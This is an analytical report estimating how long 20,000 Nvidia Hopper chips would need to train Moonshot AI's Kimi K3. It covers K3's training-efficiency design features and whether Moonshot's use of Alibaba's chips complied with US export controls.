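Moonshot has more bargaining power than it did in 2024. Credits made up perhaps two-fifths of the money it raised that February, but it has since raised billions of dollars from many investors and can afford to pay other suppliers. It still has to find suppliers with chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia capacity at European cloud companies in November 2026. The Information reports that Moonshot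 dropped its Indonesian deal the same month, after Washington announced new limits on remote access. If American rules close off these foreign sources, Moonshot will depend more on the few Chinese companies that already have large numbers of Nvidia chips, including Alibaba, whose bargaining position would then be stronger.

### How similar are the American deals?

Alibaba was trying to repeat Microsoft's success with OpenAI, according to Futu. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power through its Azure cloud, and Amazon did much the same with Anthropic. In both deals, the AI developer spent much of the investor's money on the investor's cloud, which raises the same questions about circular revenue. If the Financial Times's source was right, Alibaba kept its money in escrow instead of transferring cash to the start-up as Microsoft and Amazon did.

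Alibaba was already developing its own language model, Qwen, when it invested in Moonshot, whereas Microsoft had no comparable model when it first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft later put OpenAI's models into its main products. Google's relationship with Anthropic is a closer parallel to Alibaba's with Moonshot. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power, while its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

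But Google gives up less than Alibaba does when it supplies a competitor, because it designs its own AI chips, has them made by the world's leading manufacturers and can also buy Nvidia's newest products. Alibaba designs chips too, but US restrictions limit both its purchases from Nvidia and its access to the most advanced chip factories. Moonshot also has far fewer alternatives than Anthropic, which can choose between several American cloud companies with large supplies of advanced chips.

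Alibaba's investment also doesn't seem to have given it special access to K3, which anyone can download, including Alibaba's rivals. Microsoft, by contrast, obtained privileged rights to OpenAI's technology.

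## How long would 20,000 Hopper chips need to train Kimi K3?

Moonshot could have pretrained K3 in roughly two to ten weeks with 20,000 H200s, but it would have needed between two months and a year with the same number of H20s. These ranges are wide mainly because Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used, but the type of chip affects the training time even more.

### The four Hopper chips

Chip makers measure speed in FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. This table gives Nvidia's stated speeds for the chip versions that data centres normally use for training.

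| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Link speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |

The peak speeds are for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications, a feature that training runs rarely use. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with the other chips in its machine, counting both directions.

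The H100, H200 and H800 have the same peak arithmetic speed. Compared with the H100, the H200 has more and faster memory, and the H800 has slower links. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's peak arithmetic speed, although its memory and links are about as good.

Alibaba denies that it supplied H200s. Training would take about as long on H800s as on H200s, but much longer on H20s.

### How much arithmetic does training take?

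A standard estimate for a training run is:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. The first 2 come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. For each active parameter, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total.

The training software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6. The adjustment itself takes very little computation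 by comparison, because the software makes it only once per batch of millions of tokens.

K3's active parameter count is the best-supported part of the estimate. Tencent Technology reports 104.2 billion, and the count in Tim Rots's open-source reimplementation, based on the published design, is 104.1 billion. At 6 FLOP per active parameter, each training token takes about 625 billion FLOP.

Some early commentary on K3 assumed about 65 billion active parameters, so training estimates based on that figure are too low by a factor of 1.6. If they also assumed that Moonshot scaled the number of training tokens in proportion to active parameters, both numbers rise by a factor of 1.6, and the total by a factor of about 2.6.

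Since Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's token total, the best we can do is to try several:

- **15.5 trillion tokens** is the amount Moonshot used for K2. K3 is a much larger model, so this is probably near the low end.
- **30 trillion** is about what K2.5 had seen by the end of its training, because Moonshot made it by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.
- **50 trillion** would give K3 about as many tokens per active parameter as K2 had, which was around 475.

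The middle figure seems the most natural guess, but it is still a guess.

### How fast is the cluster?

Chips never reach their peak speed throughout a training run. They spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some chips finish their share of a step before others. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a run actually achieves. At 35% utilisation, the speed of 20,000 H200s is:

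**20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second**

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP a day. A cluster of 20,000 H20s at the same utilisation does about 9 × 10²² FLOP.

Published training runs suggest that 35% is achievable but a little optimistic. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. But every token in that model passes through all the parameters, so Meta didn't have to send tokens between experts on different chips, which Moonshot has to do.

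DeepSeek's V3 is a better comparison because it is a mixture-of-experts model trained on H800s. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the figure would probably have been lower with 16-bit arithmetic alone.

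The research organisation Epoch AI uses lower figures for Chinese models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts pretraining on H800s mostly between 15% and 35%, which is lower than Epoch's usual range because the H800 is worse than the H100 at moving data. For K3, 25% may be a safer middle estimate than 35%, especially if the cluster consisted of H800s.

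AI developers make the same kind of calculation when they plan a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this for A.X K2, a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters. Its developers expected to have 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days, and they designed the model to fit the amount of computation that allowed. At 35% utilisation, that would have been about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 20,000 H200s could do in four days.

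### How long would pretraining take?

Dividing the arithmetic K3 needed by the cluster's daily output gives the following times, all at 35% utilisation.

| Tokens | Training FLOP | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 days | 108 days |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 31 days | 210 days |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 52 days | 349 days |

The 31-day run would use about 15 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, so the run would cost between $23 million and $45 million, which Moonshot could easily afford.

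The times change in proportion to the utilisation. For H200s, they are:

| Tokens | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 38 days | 23 days | 16 days | 13 days |
| 30 trillion | 73 days | 44 days | 31 days | 24 days |
| 50 trillion | 122 days | 73 days | 52 days | 41 days |

Even in the slowest of these cases, 20,000 H200s or H800s would have been enough to pretrain K3 in four months.

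The H20 times are probably somewhat too long. An H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H200 to do the same arithmetic, but its links move data just as fast, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting and should achieve higher utilisation. Assuming 60% utilisation, 20,000 H20s would need about 63, 122 or 204 days. Any of these could fit within the year between K2 and K3, but 204 days would have left Moonshot little time for anything else.

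### Would 8-bit arithmetic be faster?

Hopper chips can also calculate with less precise 8-bit numbers. Nvidia gives the H200 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in this format, twice the 16-bit figure. If Moonshot could have used 8-bit numbers for every calculation at 35% utilisation, the three H200 times would fall to 8, 16 and 26 days. Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion for the H800, at which switching from 16-bit would save about a third of the time instead of half. Nvidia gives the same figure for a slower, plug-in version of the H100.

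In practice the saving is smaller, because some calculations need more precision and the chips still have to wait for each other. DeepSeek's 343 trillion FLOP per second is only about 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak.

Moonshot probably didn't use 8-bit arithmetic to pretrain K3. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot stored some of K2's intermediate results as 8-bit numbers to save memory, but did no arithmetic in that format because early tests had shown that doing so might make the model worse. For K3, Moonshot says it prepared the model for 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results from supervised fine-tuning onward, after pretraining, to make the finished model easier to run on many kinds of hardware. This doesn't rule out 8-bit arithmetic in pretraining, but 16-bit is the more cautious assumption.

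### What does the formula leave out?

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with each other. Attention takes little compute for short texts but much more for long ones, because the model has to compare each new token with more earlier ones.

We can estimate the computation needed to compare tokens from K3's design. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, only 24 of its 93 layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, and each of these layers makes 96 separate comparisons, using lists of 128 numbers. At a context of 8,000 tokens, the length Moonshot started with, this adds roughly 2% to the formula's total. At one million tokens, it raises the computation per token to about four times what the formula gives.

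The effect on the whole run depends on how many tokens Moonshot trained at each context length. Rots lists four stages, with contexts of 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million tokens. If only 1% of the tokens came in the last stage, that stage would add about 3% to the run. The K2 stage with the longest context, 32,000 tokens, used 60 billion tokens, or 0.4% of K2's total. Long contexts therefore probably added days, not months, to K3's pretraining.

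Interruptions also add time. Meta counted 419 unexpected ones in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware, but it kept the run going more than 90% of the time. A larger cluster has more parts that can fail, so Moonshot might have lost a few days to interruptions. A team can lose weeks if a run goes badly wrong and it has to return to a much earlier version of the model. Moonshot avoided this in K2's pretraining by developing a new training method after tests on a smaller model showed signs of instability.

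Reinforcement learning is a bigger omission. In this later stage, the model attempts many tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that work. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot did this using 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run code.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model made one attempt in each sandbox and each attempt was 100,000 tokens long. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly half the compute needed for pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens.

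However, it would take more than half as long, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. The model generates one token at a time, and chips often sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, which is within both ranges, this stage would take 20,000 H200s about 25 days. The length of the attempts is invented, so the real time could easily be several times shorter or longer, but it was probably not negligible.

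### How much computing goes into research?

Before the final training run, a company also needs chips to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu found that final training runs, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

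If Moonshot were similar, the 31-day run would be a small part of the work. All the research would take 20,000 H200s about 139 days at MiniMax's share, or about 327 days at OpenAI's. For the 50-trillion-token run, the total would be 231 to 544 days.

These shares come from only three companies, and each has a wide margin of error. MiniMax's is especially uncertain because much of it comes from an estimate for a video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's. The shares measure spending rather than FLOP, which is an advantage here because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

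Moonshot released K3 a year after K2. On these figures, 20,000 H200s could have supported both the training and the research for a 30-trillion-token model in that time. A 50-trillion-token model might have needed more chips, especially since Moonshot was also working on K2.5 and K2.6. This fits the reports that the Alibaba chips were only part of Moonshot's computing power.

H20s would have taken much longer. Even at 60% utilisation and MiniMax's share, 20,000 of them would have needed about a year and a half for the 30-trillion-token model and the research behind it. If all the Alibaba chips were H20s, Moonshot must have had a lot of other computing power, or used much less for experiments than these three companies did.

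### Serving users

Moonshot also needs chips to answer users. Answering takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third as much as training. After K3 came out, so many people signed up that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

Moonshot had finished training K3 by then, so it could presumably have moved some of the training chips to this job. The shortage suggests that it didn't have many to spare. Moonshot may have been using them for other experiments, or its agreement with Alibaba may have made fewer than 20,000 chips available. Demand for K3 may also have been too high for 20,000 chips to meet.

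The H20 is much better suited to serving users than to training. To write each new token, a chip has to read many parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has about 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth. It is slower at reading long prompts, which takes more arithmetic. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that new Moonshot software made H20s 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast at this step as a baseline.

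A mixed cluster would therefore make sense. Moonshot could train on H800s or H200s and use H20s to serve users and to generate text for reinforcement learning. If the Alibaba cluster works like this, which is unclear, its 20,000 chips would have much less training power than 20,000 H200s.

### How does K3 compare with K2?

K2 is a useful comparison because Moonshot described the H800 cluster it used. Chips in the same machine communicated over Nvidia's own links. Chips in different machines communicated over an Ethernet-based network that gave each chip 400 gigabits per second, about a quarter of the speed of the links inside the machine.

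Moonshot didn't say how many machines it used to train K2, only that the training could run on any multiple of 32 machines, or 256 chips. By the formula, training K2's 32.6 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that would have taken 256 H800s 13 months, so Moonshot almost certainly used more. It would have taken about 50 days with 2,048 H800s, the number DeepSeek used for V3, and five days with 20,000.

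K3 took between 3 and 10 times as much arithmetic as K2, depending on the number of tokens. In the 50-trillion-token case, Moonshot would have done about ten times as much arithmetic on about ten times as many chips as in this 2,048-chip example, so the run would have taken about the same time. A cluster of 20,000 is therefore a believable size for a company that wanted to train a much bigger model without making its researchers wait much longer. (Moonshot says K3 also got more capability out of each FLOP than K2, but that doesn't change how many FLOP a given run takes.)

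K3 also needs more memory than K2 because it is larger. Moonshot spread K2's parameters and accumulated gradients over 256 chips, at 6 bytes per parameter. The same arrangement for K3 would take about 65 GB per chip, leaving 15 GB free on an H800 and 76 GB on an H200, and training also needs space for intermediate results. Moonshot could have spread K3 over 512 or more chips to reduce the memory needed on each, so the H800 remains possible, but the H200 would have made training easier.

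### Did Moonshot need 20,000 chips?

Moonshot could have trained K3 with far fewer than 20,000 chips. At 25% utilisation, about 10,000 H800s could pretrain K3 on 30 trillion tokens in three months, and about 5,000 could do it in six. That fits Tencent Technology's view that a few thousand chips could be enough.

The calculation suggests that a few months' use of 20,000 H200s or H800s before July 2026 would have given Moonshot enough computing power to pretrain K3 without any Blackwell chips. It can't confirm Bloomberg's figure. Whether Moonshot pretrained K3 this way depends on when it got access to the cluster and what else it was running there.

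## How does Kimi K3's design ease training on Hopper chips?

K3 is far too big for one machine, so Moonshot has to divide it among hundreds of chips that exchange large amounts of data. Some parts of K3's design reduce this exchange, while others reduce the memory or arithmetic that training needs. Most of these features would help on any hardware, so they are weak evidence of which chips Moonshot used.

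### How much memory does training take?

K3's weights alone fill 5.56 terabytes in 16-bit format. A machine with eight H800s has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory, and one with eight H200s has 1.13.

Training needs several times more memory. For every parameter, the chips also store a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. *MoonEP* (Chen, Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a software library that Moonshot published with K3, keeps gradients as 32-bit numbers. The optimiser, the part of the training software that makes the adjustments, usually needs two more 32-bit numbers per parameter: a more precise copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits, and a running average of recent gradients.

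| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for K3 (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 5.6 |
| Gradient | 4 | 11.1 |
| Precise copy of the parameter | 4 | 11.1 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 11.1 |
| All together | 14 | 38.9 |

The last two items assume common practice, and Moonshot may have found ways to store less. But the total is consistent with Tencent Technology's estimate of "tens of terabytes". It would fill the memory of about 490 H800s or 280 H200s, leaving no room for the data being processed. Moonshot already saves memory by using the Muon optimiser. The more common Adam keeps two running averages instead of one, which would add 11 terabytes.

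Almost all of this memory goes to the experts. Each expert the router can pick has three 3,584-by-3,072 matrices, or about 33 million parameters. K3 has 896 of these experts in each of 92 layers, for a total of 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model.

### How does Moonshot split the model?

Developers can split a model by layer, so that one group of chips runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next group. They can also split it by expert. Each chip in a group then stores some of a layer's experts, and tokens travel to whichever chips hold the experts they need. For very long texts, developers can also split by sequence, so that each chip processes one stretch of the text.

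According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot divided K2's layers among 16 groups of chips and each layer's experts among the 16 chips in a group, so one copy of K2 occupied 256 chips. Further copies processed different text at the same time. If Moonshot split K3 the same way, each chip would hold about six of its layers and 56 experts from each.

Splitting the model solves the memory problem but creates a lot of network traffic, mostly because of the experts. A token moves between groups of layers only a few times, but it travels to its experts and back in each of the 92 expert layers. The backward pass repeats both trips, for a total of 368 transfers per token. The next layer can't start on a token until the experts' results for that token have returned.

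A typical Hopper machine has only eight chips, so many of these trips have to use the slower network between machines. SourcePulse's *DeepEP by deepseek-ai* lists speeds of up to 158 gigabytes per second within a machine and 58 between machines for DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for this kind of traffic.

### Sparse routing and narrower experts

K3 uses sparse routing, so each token uses only 16 of a layer's 896 experts. This reduces arithmetic but not memory use. A model that used all of K3's parameters for every token would need about 27 times as much arithmetic.

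K2 used 8 experts per token, so moving to 16 would normally have doubled the traffic in each layer. Moonshot avoided this with LatentMoE, a technique that Nvidia proposed in January 2026, according to Tencent Technology. Inside the model, each token is a list of 7,168 numbers. K3 condenses the list to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the experts, and expands the combined result afterwards. The amount sent per token in each layer is therefore the same as before:

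- **K2:** 8 experts × 7,168 numbers = 57,344
- **K3:** 16 experts × 3,584 numbers = 57,344

Each token still causes about 53% more traffic in K3 than in K2, because K3 has 92 expert layers and K2 had 60. Without LatentMoE, it would have caused about three times as much as in K2. K3 also does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token, so traffic per unit of arithmetic has fallen by about half.

The narrower lists don't fully explain that improvement. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the ratio of the time a chip spends sending data to the time it spends running the experts. The width of the list cancels out, because halving it halves both the data sent and the arithmetic each expert does. On the model's side, the ratio depends on the experts' inner width, which Moonshot raised from 2,048 in K2 to 3,072 in K3. Each number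 sent now leads to 50% more arithmetic, so the chips have more work to do while they wait for data.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers, replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory. Each layer has 96 attention heads working in parallel, and each head keeps a grid of 128 by 128 numbers. For each new token, the head fades the old contents, removes what it had stored under a similar label, and writes the new information. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, so the total work grows linearly with length.

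Based on Chen and colleagues' operation counts, the KDA memories add less than half a percent to K3's training arithmetic at any text length. The remaining 24 layers use full attention, so each token takes about four times as much arithmetic in a million-token text as in a short one. If all 93 layers used full attention, each token would take about twelve times as much.

Moonshot kept those 24 layers because a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. The mixture seems to work well. Moonshot reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed its context after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything, up to a million tokens.

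KDA also reduces traffic when Moonshot splits a long text among chips. If eight chips share a million tokens, each chip has to pass on about 144 megabytes for a full-attention layer, even in compressed form. For a KDA layer, it passes on two summaries of about 3 megabytes each. One describes what its stretch of text adds to the memory, and the other describes how it changes what was already there. Both are necessary. When Rots just added up the chips' memories, the results were wrong by more than 10%.

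A further change makes KDA run faster on Nvidia's chips. An H100's matrix units are about 15 times as fast as its general-purpose units, but they can't be used to update the memory one token at a time, so Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens together. This requires dividing by the accumulated fading. In an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi Linear, the memory could fade so far in one step that the result was too large for the 16-bit format, so part of the calculation had to use a slower method.

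K3 keeps at least 0.67% of the memory's contents at each step, so over 16 tokens the multiplier stays below about 5 × 10³⁴, which the format can hold. Diogenes credits this change with a tenfold improvement in hardware use, but that can only apply to this part of the calculation, because KDA's memories account for so little of the total arithmetic.

### Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals help K3 learn more from each unit of training arithmetic, but they don't make the arithmetic less demanding. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the contributions of early layers can get lost as the total grows. K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and each layer receives a weighted mixture of the earlier blocks' outputs, with weights that depend on the token. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls this the only major architectural change that isn't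 an efficiency tweak.

Chen and colleagues report that a standard model needs 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same quality as one with Attention Residuals. However, Attention Residuals increase traffic, because later layers need results from blocks on other chips. Moonshot reduced the extra time to about 4% by having each chip keep the results it has already received, so the net gain is about 1.2 times.

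*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) offers some outside evidence for the idea. It tested variants in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. At that size, the best variant lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8.2% compared with a standard design. It also ran faster than Moonshot's version. But K3 is more than 350 times larger, and a gain in a small model may shrink or disappear in a big one.

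### How does Moonshot keep the chips equally busy?

Every chip in a group has to wait for the slowest one. If one chip receives 30% more tokens than average, the experts' part of the step takes about 30% longer for the whole group. Some imbalance is natural, because the router may send far more tokens to some experts than to others.

Moonshot's first remedy is to adjust the router. On average, each expert should receive one token in 56. After each batch, the training software calculates the change to each expert's scores that would have given it that share, then applies the change to the next batch. DeepSeek's earlier method changed the scores by a fixed amount each time, which works less well with 896 experts because large changes overshoot and small ones take too long.

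This evens out the loads over time, but any single batch can still be uneven. MoonEP corrects this by counting the tokens going to each chip, temporarily copying overloaded experts to chips with spare capacity and dividing the tokens between the copies. Every chip then processes exactly the same number of tokens. After the backward pass, MoonEP adds the copies' gradients to those of the original experts.

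Equal loads also save memory. DeepEP has to reserve space in case every token goes to the same chip. With eight chips handling 4,096 tokens each, DeepEP would need about 3.8 gigabytes per chip for K3, compared with 0.5 for MoonEP. In Moonshot's own test on eight H20s, training with DeepEP slowed as the imbalance grew and eventually ran out of memory, while MoonEP's speed stayed the same.

The H20 is a favourable chip for that test because its links are more than twice as fast as the H800's, and it computes slowly enough to leave plenty of time to copy experts in the background. MoonEP would probably still help on H800s, but Moonshot's test doesn't show by how much.

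For training, *MoonEP* also requires each chip to reserve as many spare slots for the copies as it has experts of its own in a layer. If eight chips share K3's experts, each needs 112 slots. With their gradients, these take up about 22 gigabytes, more than a quarter of an H800's memory. If 64 chips share the experts, the slots and gradients would take up less than 3 gigabytes per chip.

### How does Moonshot save memory during a step?

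The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass. K3's experts alone produce about 29 megabytes of activations per token if the software keeps both the data sent to the experts and the results of their first calculations. An assembly line of chips processes several batches at once, so each chip in the first group has to store about as much as if it ran every layer for one batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch, that would be about 117 gigabytes, which is more than an H800's total memory.

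According to Tencent Technology, Moonshot wrote a program called the Unified Activation Manager that can leave each piece of this data on the GPU, move it to the machine's ordinary memory, compress it to 8-bit numbers, or delete it and recalculate it later.

Each way of saving memory has a drawback. Moving data takes up the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine, and compression loses some precision. Recalculating everything would repeat the forward pass and add about a third to the arithmetic, so recalculation makes sense mainly for results that are quick to reproduce.

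Ordinary memory is the most plentiful option. K2's machines had 250 gigabytes of it per chip, about three times the H800's own memory. According to Rots, Moonshot also kept part of the gradients there when training K3.

### Is K3 really 2.5 times as efficient as K2?

Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", meaning that K2's approach needs about 2.5 times as much training computation as K3's to reach the same validation loss. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

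Researchers usually compare the training efficiency of two approaches by training a series of smaller models with each, plotting each model's loss against its training compute in FLOP, and fitting a curve to each series. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the 2.5 figure comes from two such curves, with K3's reaching the same loss as K2's using 2.5 times fewer FLOP.

If the gain holds at full size, it would save a lot of training time when chips are limited. Training K3 on 30 trillion tokens would take about a month on 20,000 H200s, and matching its loss with K2's methods would take about two and a half months on the same chips.

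The 2.5-fold gain doesn't measure how fast the chips work, so Open Source For You (2026) is probably mistaken in describing MoonEP as a key part of it. MoonEP helps the chips finish the arithmetic sooner without changing how much arithmetic the model needs. Its benefit, like that of the activation manager, would come on top of the 2.5-fold gain.

Moonshot attributes the gain to the architecture, training methods and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If the 1.25 from Attention Residuals carries over fully to K3, the other changes would account for a factor of two. Better data could be a large part of that, and the gain could overstate K3's improvement if the new training data resembles the validation text more closely. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee an equal improvement on practical tasks.

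Outsiders can't currently check the figure. They can download both models and compare their losses on any text, but without K3's token count they can't calculate how much arithmetic its training took. They also can't repeat the training, because Moonshot hasn't released the data. The published KDA software covers only the forward pass.

They could test part of the claim by training small versions of both architectures on the same public data. They could start from the K3-style designs Rots has published, which range from 20 million to 14.5 billion parameters. This would show how much of the gain comes from the architecture, although only at small sizes.

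A 2.5-fold gain in a year is believable because Moonshot changed so many things. But the exact number depends on which validation text Moonshot chose and how well the curves predict results at full size.

### Which measures matter most on Hopper chips?

The measures that reduce traffic matter most when the chips are fast and the links between them are slow. The table shows the estimated time for K3's expert traffic relative to the time for all the training arithmetic. The estimates assume that the chips reach half their peak speed while calculating, that all the traffic uses the link shown, and that the network between machines is as fast as K2's.

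| Chips and link | Speed each way (GB per second) | Traffic time as a share of arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|
| H800 or H200, between machines | 50 | 67% |
| H20, between machines | 50 | 10% |
| H800, inside an eight-chip machine | 200 | 17% |
| H200, inside an eight-chip machine | 450 | 7% |
| Blackwell GB200, inside a 72-chip rack | 900 | 9% |

Chips can send data for one batch while calculating another, so much of this time needn't slow training. But it's much harder to hide 67% this way than 9%. MoonEP also reduces traffic by sending a token to each chip only once, even if that chip holds several of the token's experts.

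A Blackwell chip's links are no faster than an H200's relative to its computing speed, but fast links connect 72 chips in a Blackwell rack instead of eight. Together, the 72 chips have about 13 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold K3's weights twice, so the experts can be spread across many chips without using the slow network. LatentMoE and the measures that save GPU memory therefore help more on H800s, and to a lesser extent on H200s, than on these racks.

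Balancing the loads matters on both, and may matter more on the racks, because when more chips share the experts, more of them wait for the busiest one, and the spare copies take up less of each chip's memory. Sparse routing, KDA and Attention Residuals save arithmetic or make better use of it, which helps on any chip. They would be especially valuable on H20s, where arithmetic is the main limit and the network hardly matters.

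The design suits a company with a limited number of Hopper chips, but that doesn't mean Moonshot trained K3 on them. LatentMoE comes from Nvidia, which has no shortage of chips, and American companies also want cheaper training. Moonshot's KDA software runs only on Hopper or newer Nvidia chips, including Blackwell. Moonshot is also preparing a version of MoonEP for the Zhenwu, an AI processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head.

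## Was it lawful for Moonshot to use these Hopper chips?

Moonshot probably broke no US rule by renting Hopper chips from Alibaba in July 2026. It is harder to say whether the chips had reached the servers legally. That depends on which Hopper model they are, when and from whom their owner bought them, and which country the servers are in. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, which Alibaba denies. The details of the purchase and the location of the servers remain unclear.

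### Who has to follow the US rules?

US export controls apply mainly to companies that sell or move chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to ship certain chips to China, whether directly or through a third country, or to transfer them to a new user inside China. The controls still apply after a chip is sold, so they can cover a deal between two Chinese companies.

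A customer who only runs programs on another company's chips faces much less legal risk, and Moonshot didn't need a licence of its own. But the rules forbid anyone from buying, storing, servicing or using a chip they know was exported illegally. If smugglers had supplied the chips, whether Moonshot broke the rules would depend on what it knew. BIS can't easily fine a Chinese company that has no business in America, but it can cut the company off from American technology by adding it to a trade blacklist called the Entity List.

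### How have the rules changed for each chip?

BIS scores chips by "total processing performance", which is their peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they process. The H100, H200 and H800 all score 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The first broad controls, dated 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip in China if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The H100 met both conditions, but the H800 had slower links and met only the first, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

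A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links, so the H800's score alone was enough to require a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it to the H800 immediately.

The 2023 rule also covered some slower chips, depending on their performance per square millimetre. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below these limits. Its score is slightly under a threshold of 2,400, and its processor is large enough to keep the performance per square millimetre low. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company that the H20 needed one too, because of its fast memory and links. The government changed its position that July and began granting licences in August, after Nvidia agreed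 to give it 15% of the revenue.

The H200 reached the market in 2024, after the US tightened its export limits, so Nvidia has always needed a licence to sell it in China.

| Chip | Sales to China without a licence | US licensing policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Never | Case by case |
| H200 | Never | Case by case |
| H800 | Until 23 October 2023 | Refusal likely |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | Licences available since August 2025 |

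The last column is partly theoretical for now. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China.

### What did the H200 licences require?

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a "presumption of denial" to license applications for the H200, meaning it normally rejected them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB per second.

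The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, which practically rules out the H800, because Nvidia made it for China and sold almost none to American customers.

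The buyer must also screen its customers and control who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries. So if Alibaba rented licensed H200s to Moonshot, the application should list Moonshot, and BIS might already have a record that would settle the argument over the type of chip.

The January rule eases licensing only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad. So Alibaba had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s bound for Beijing than for Kuala Lumpur.

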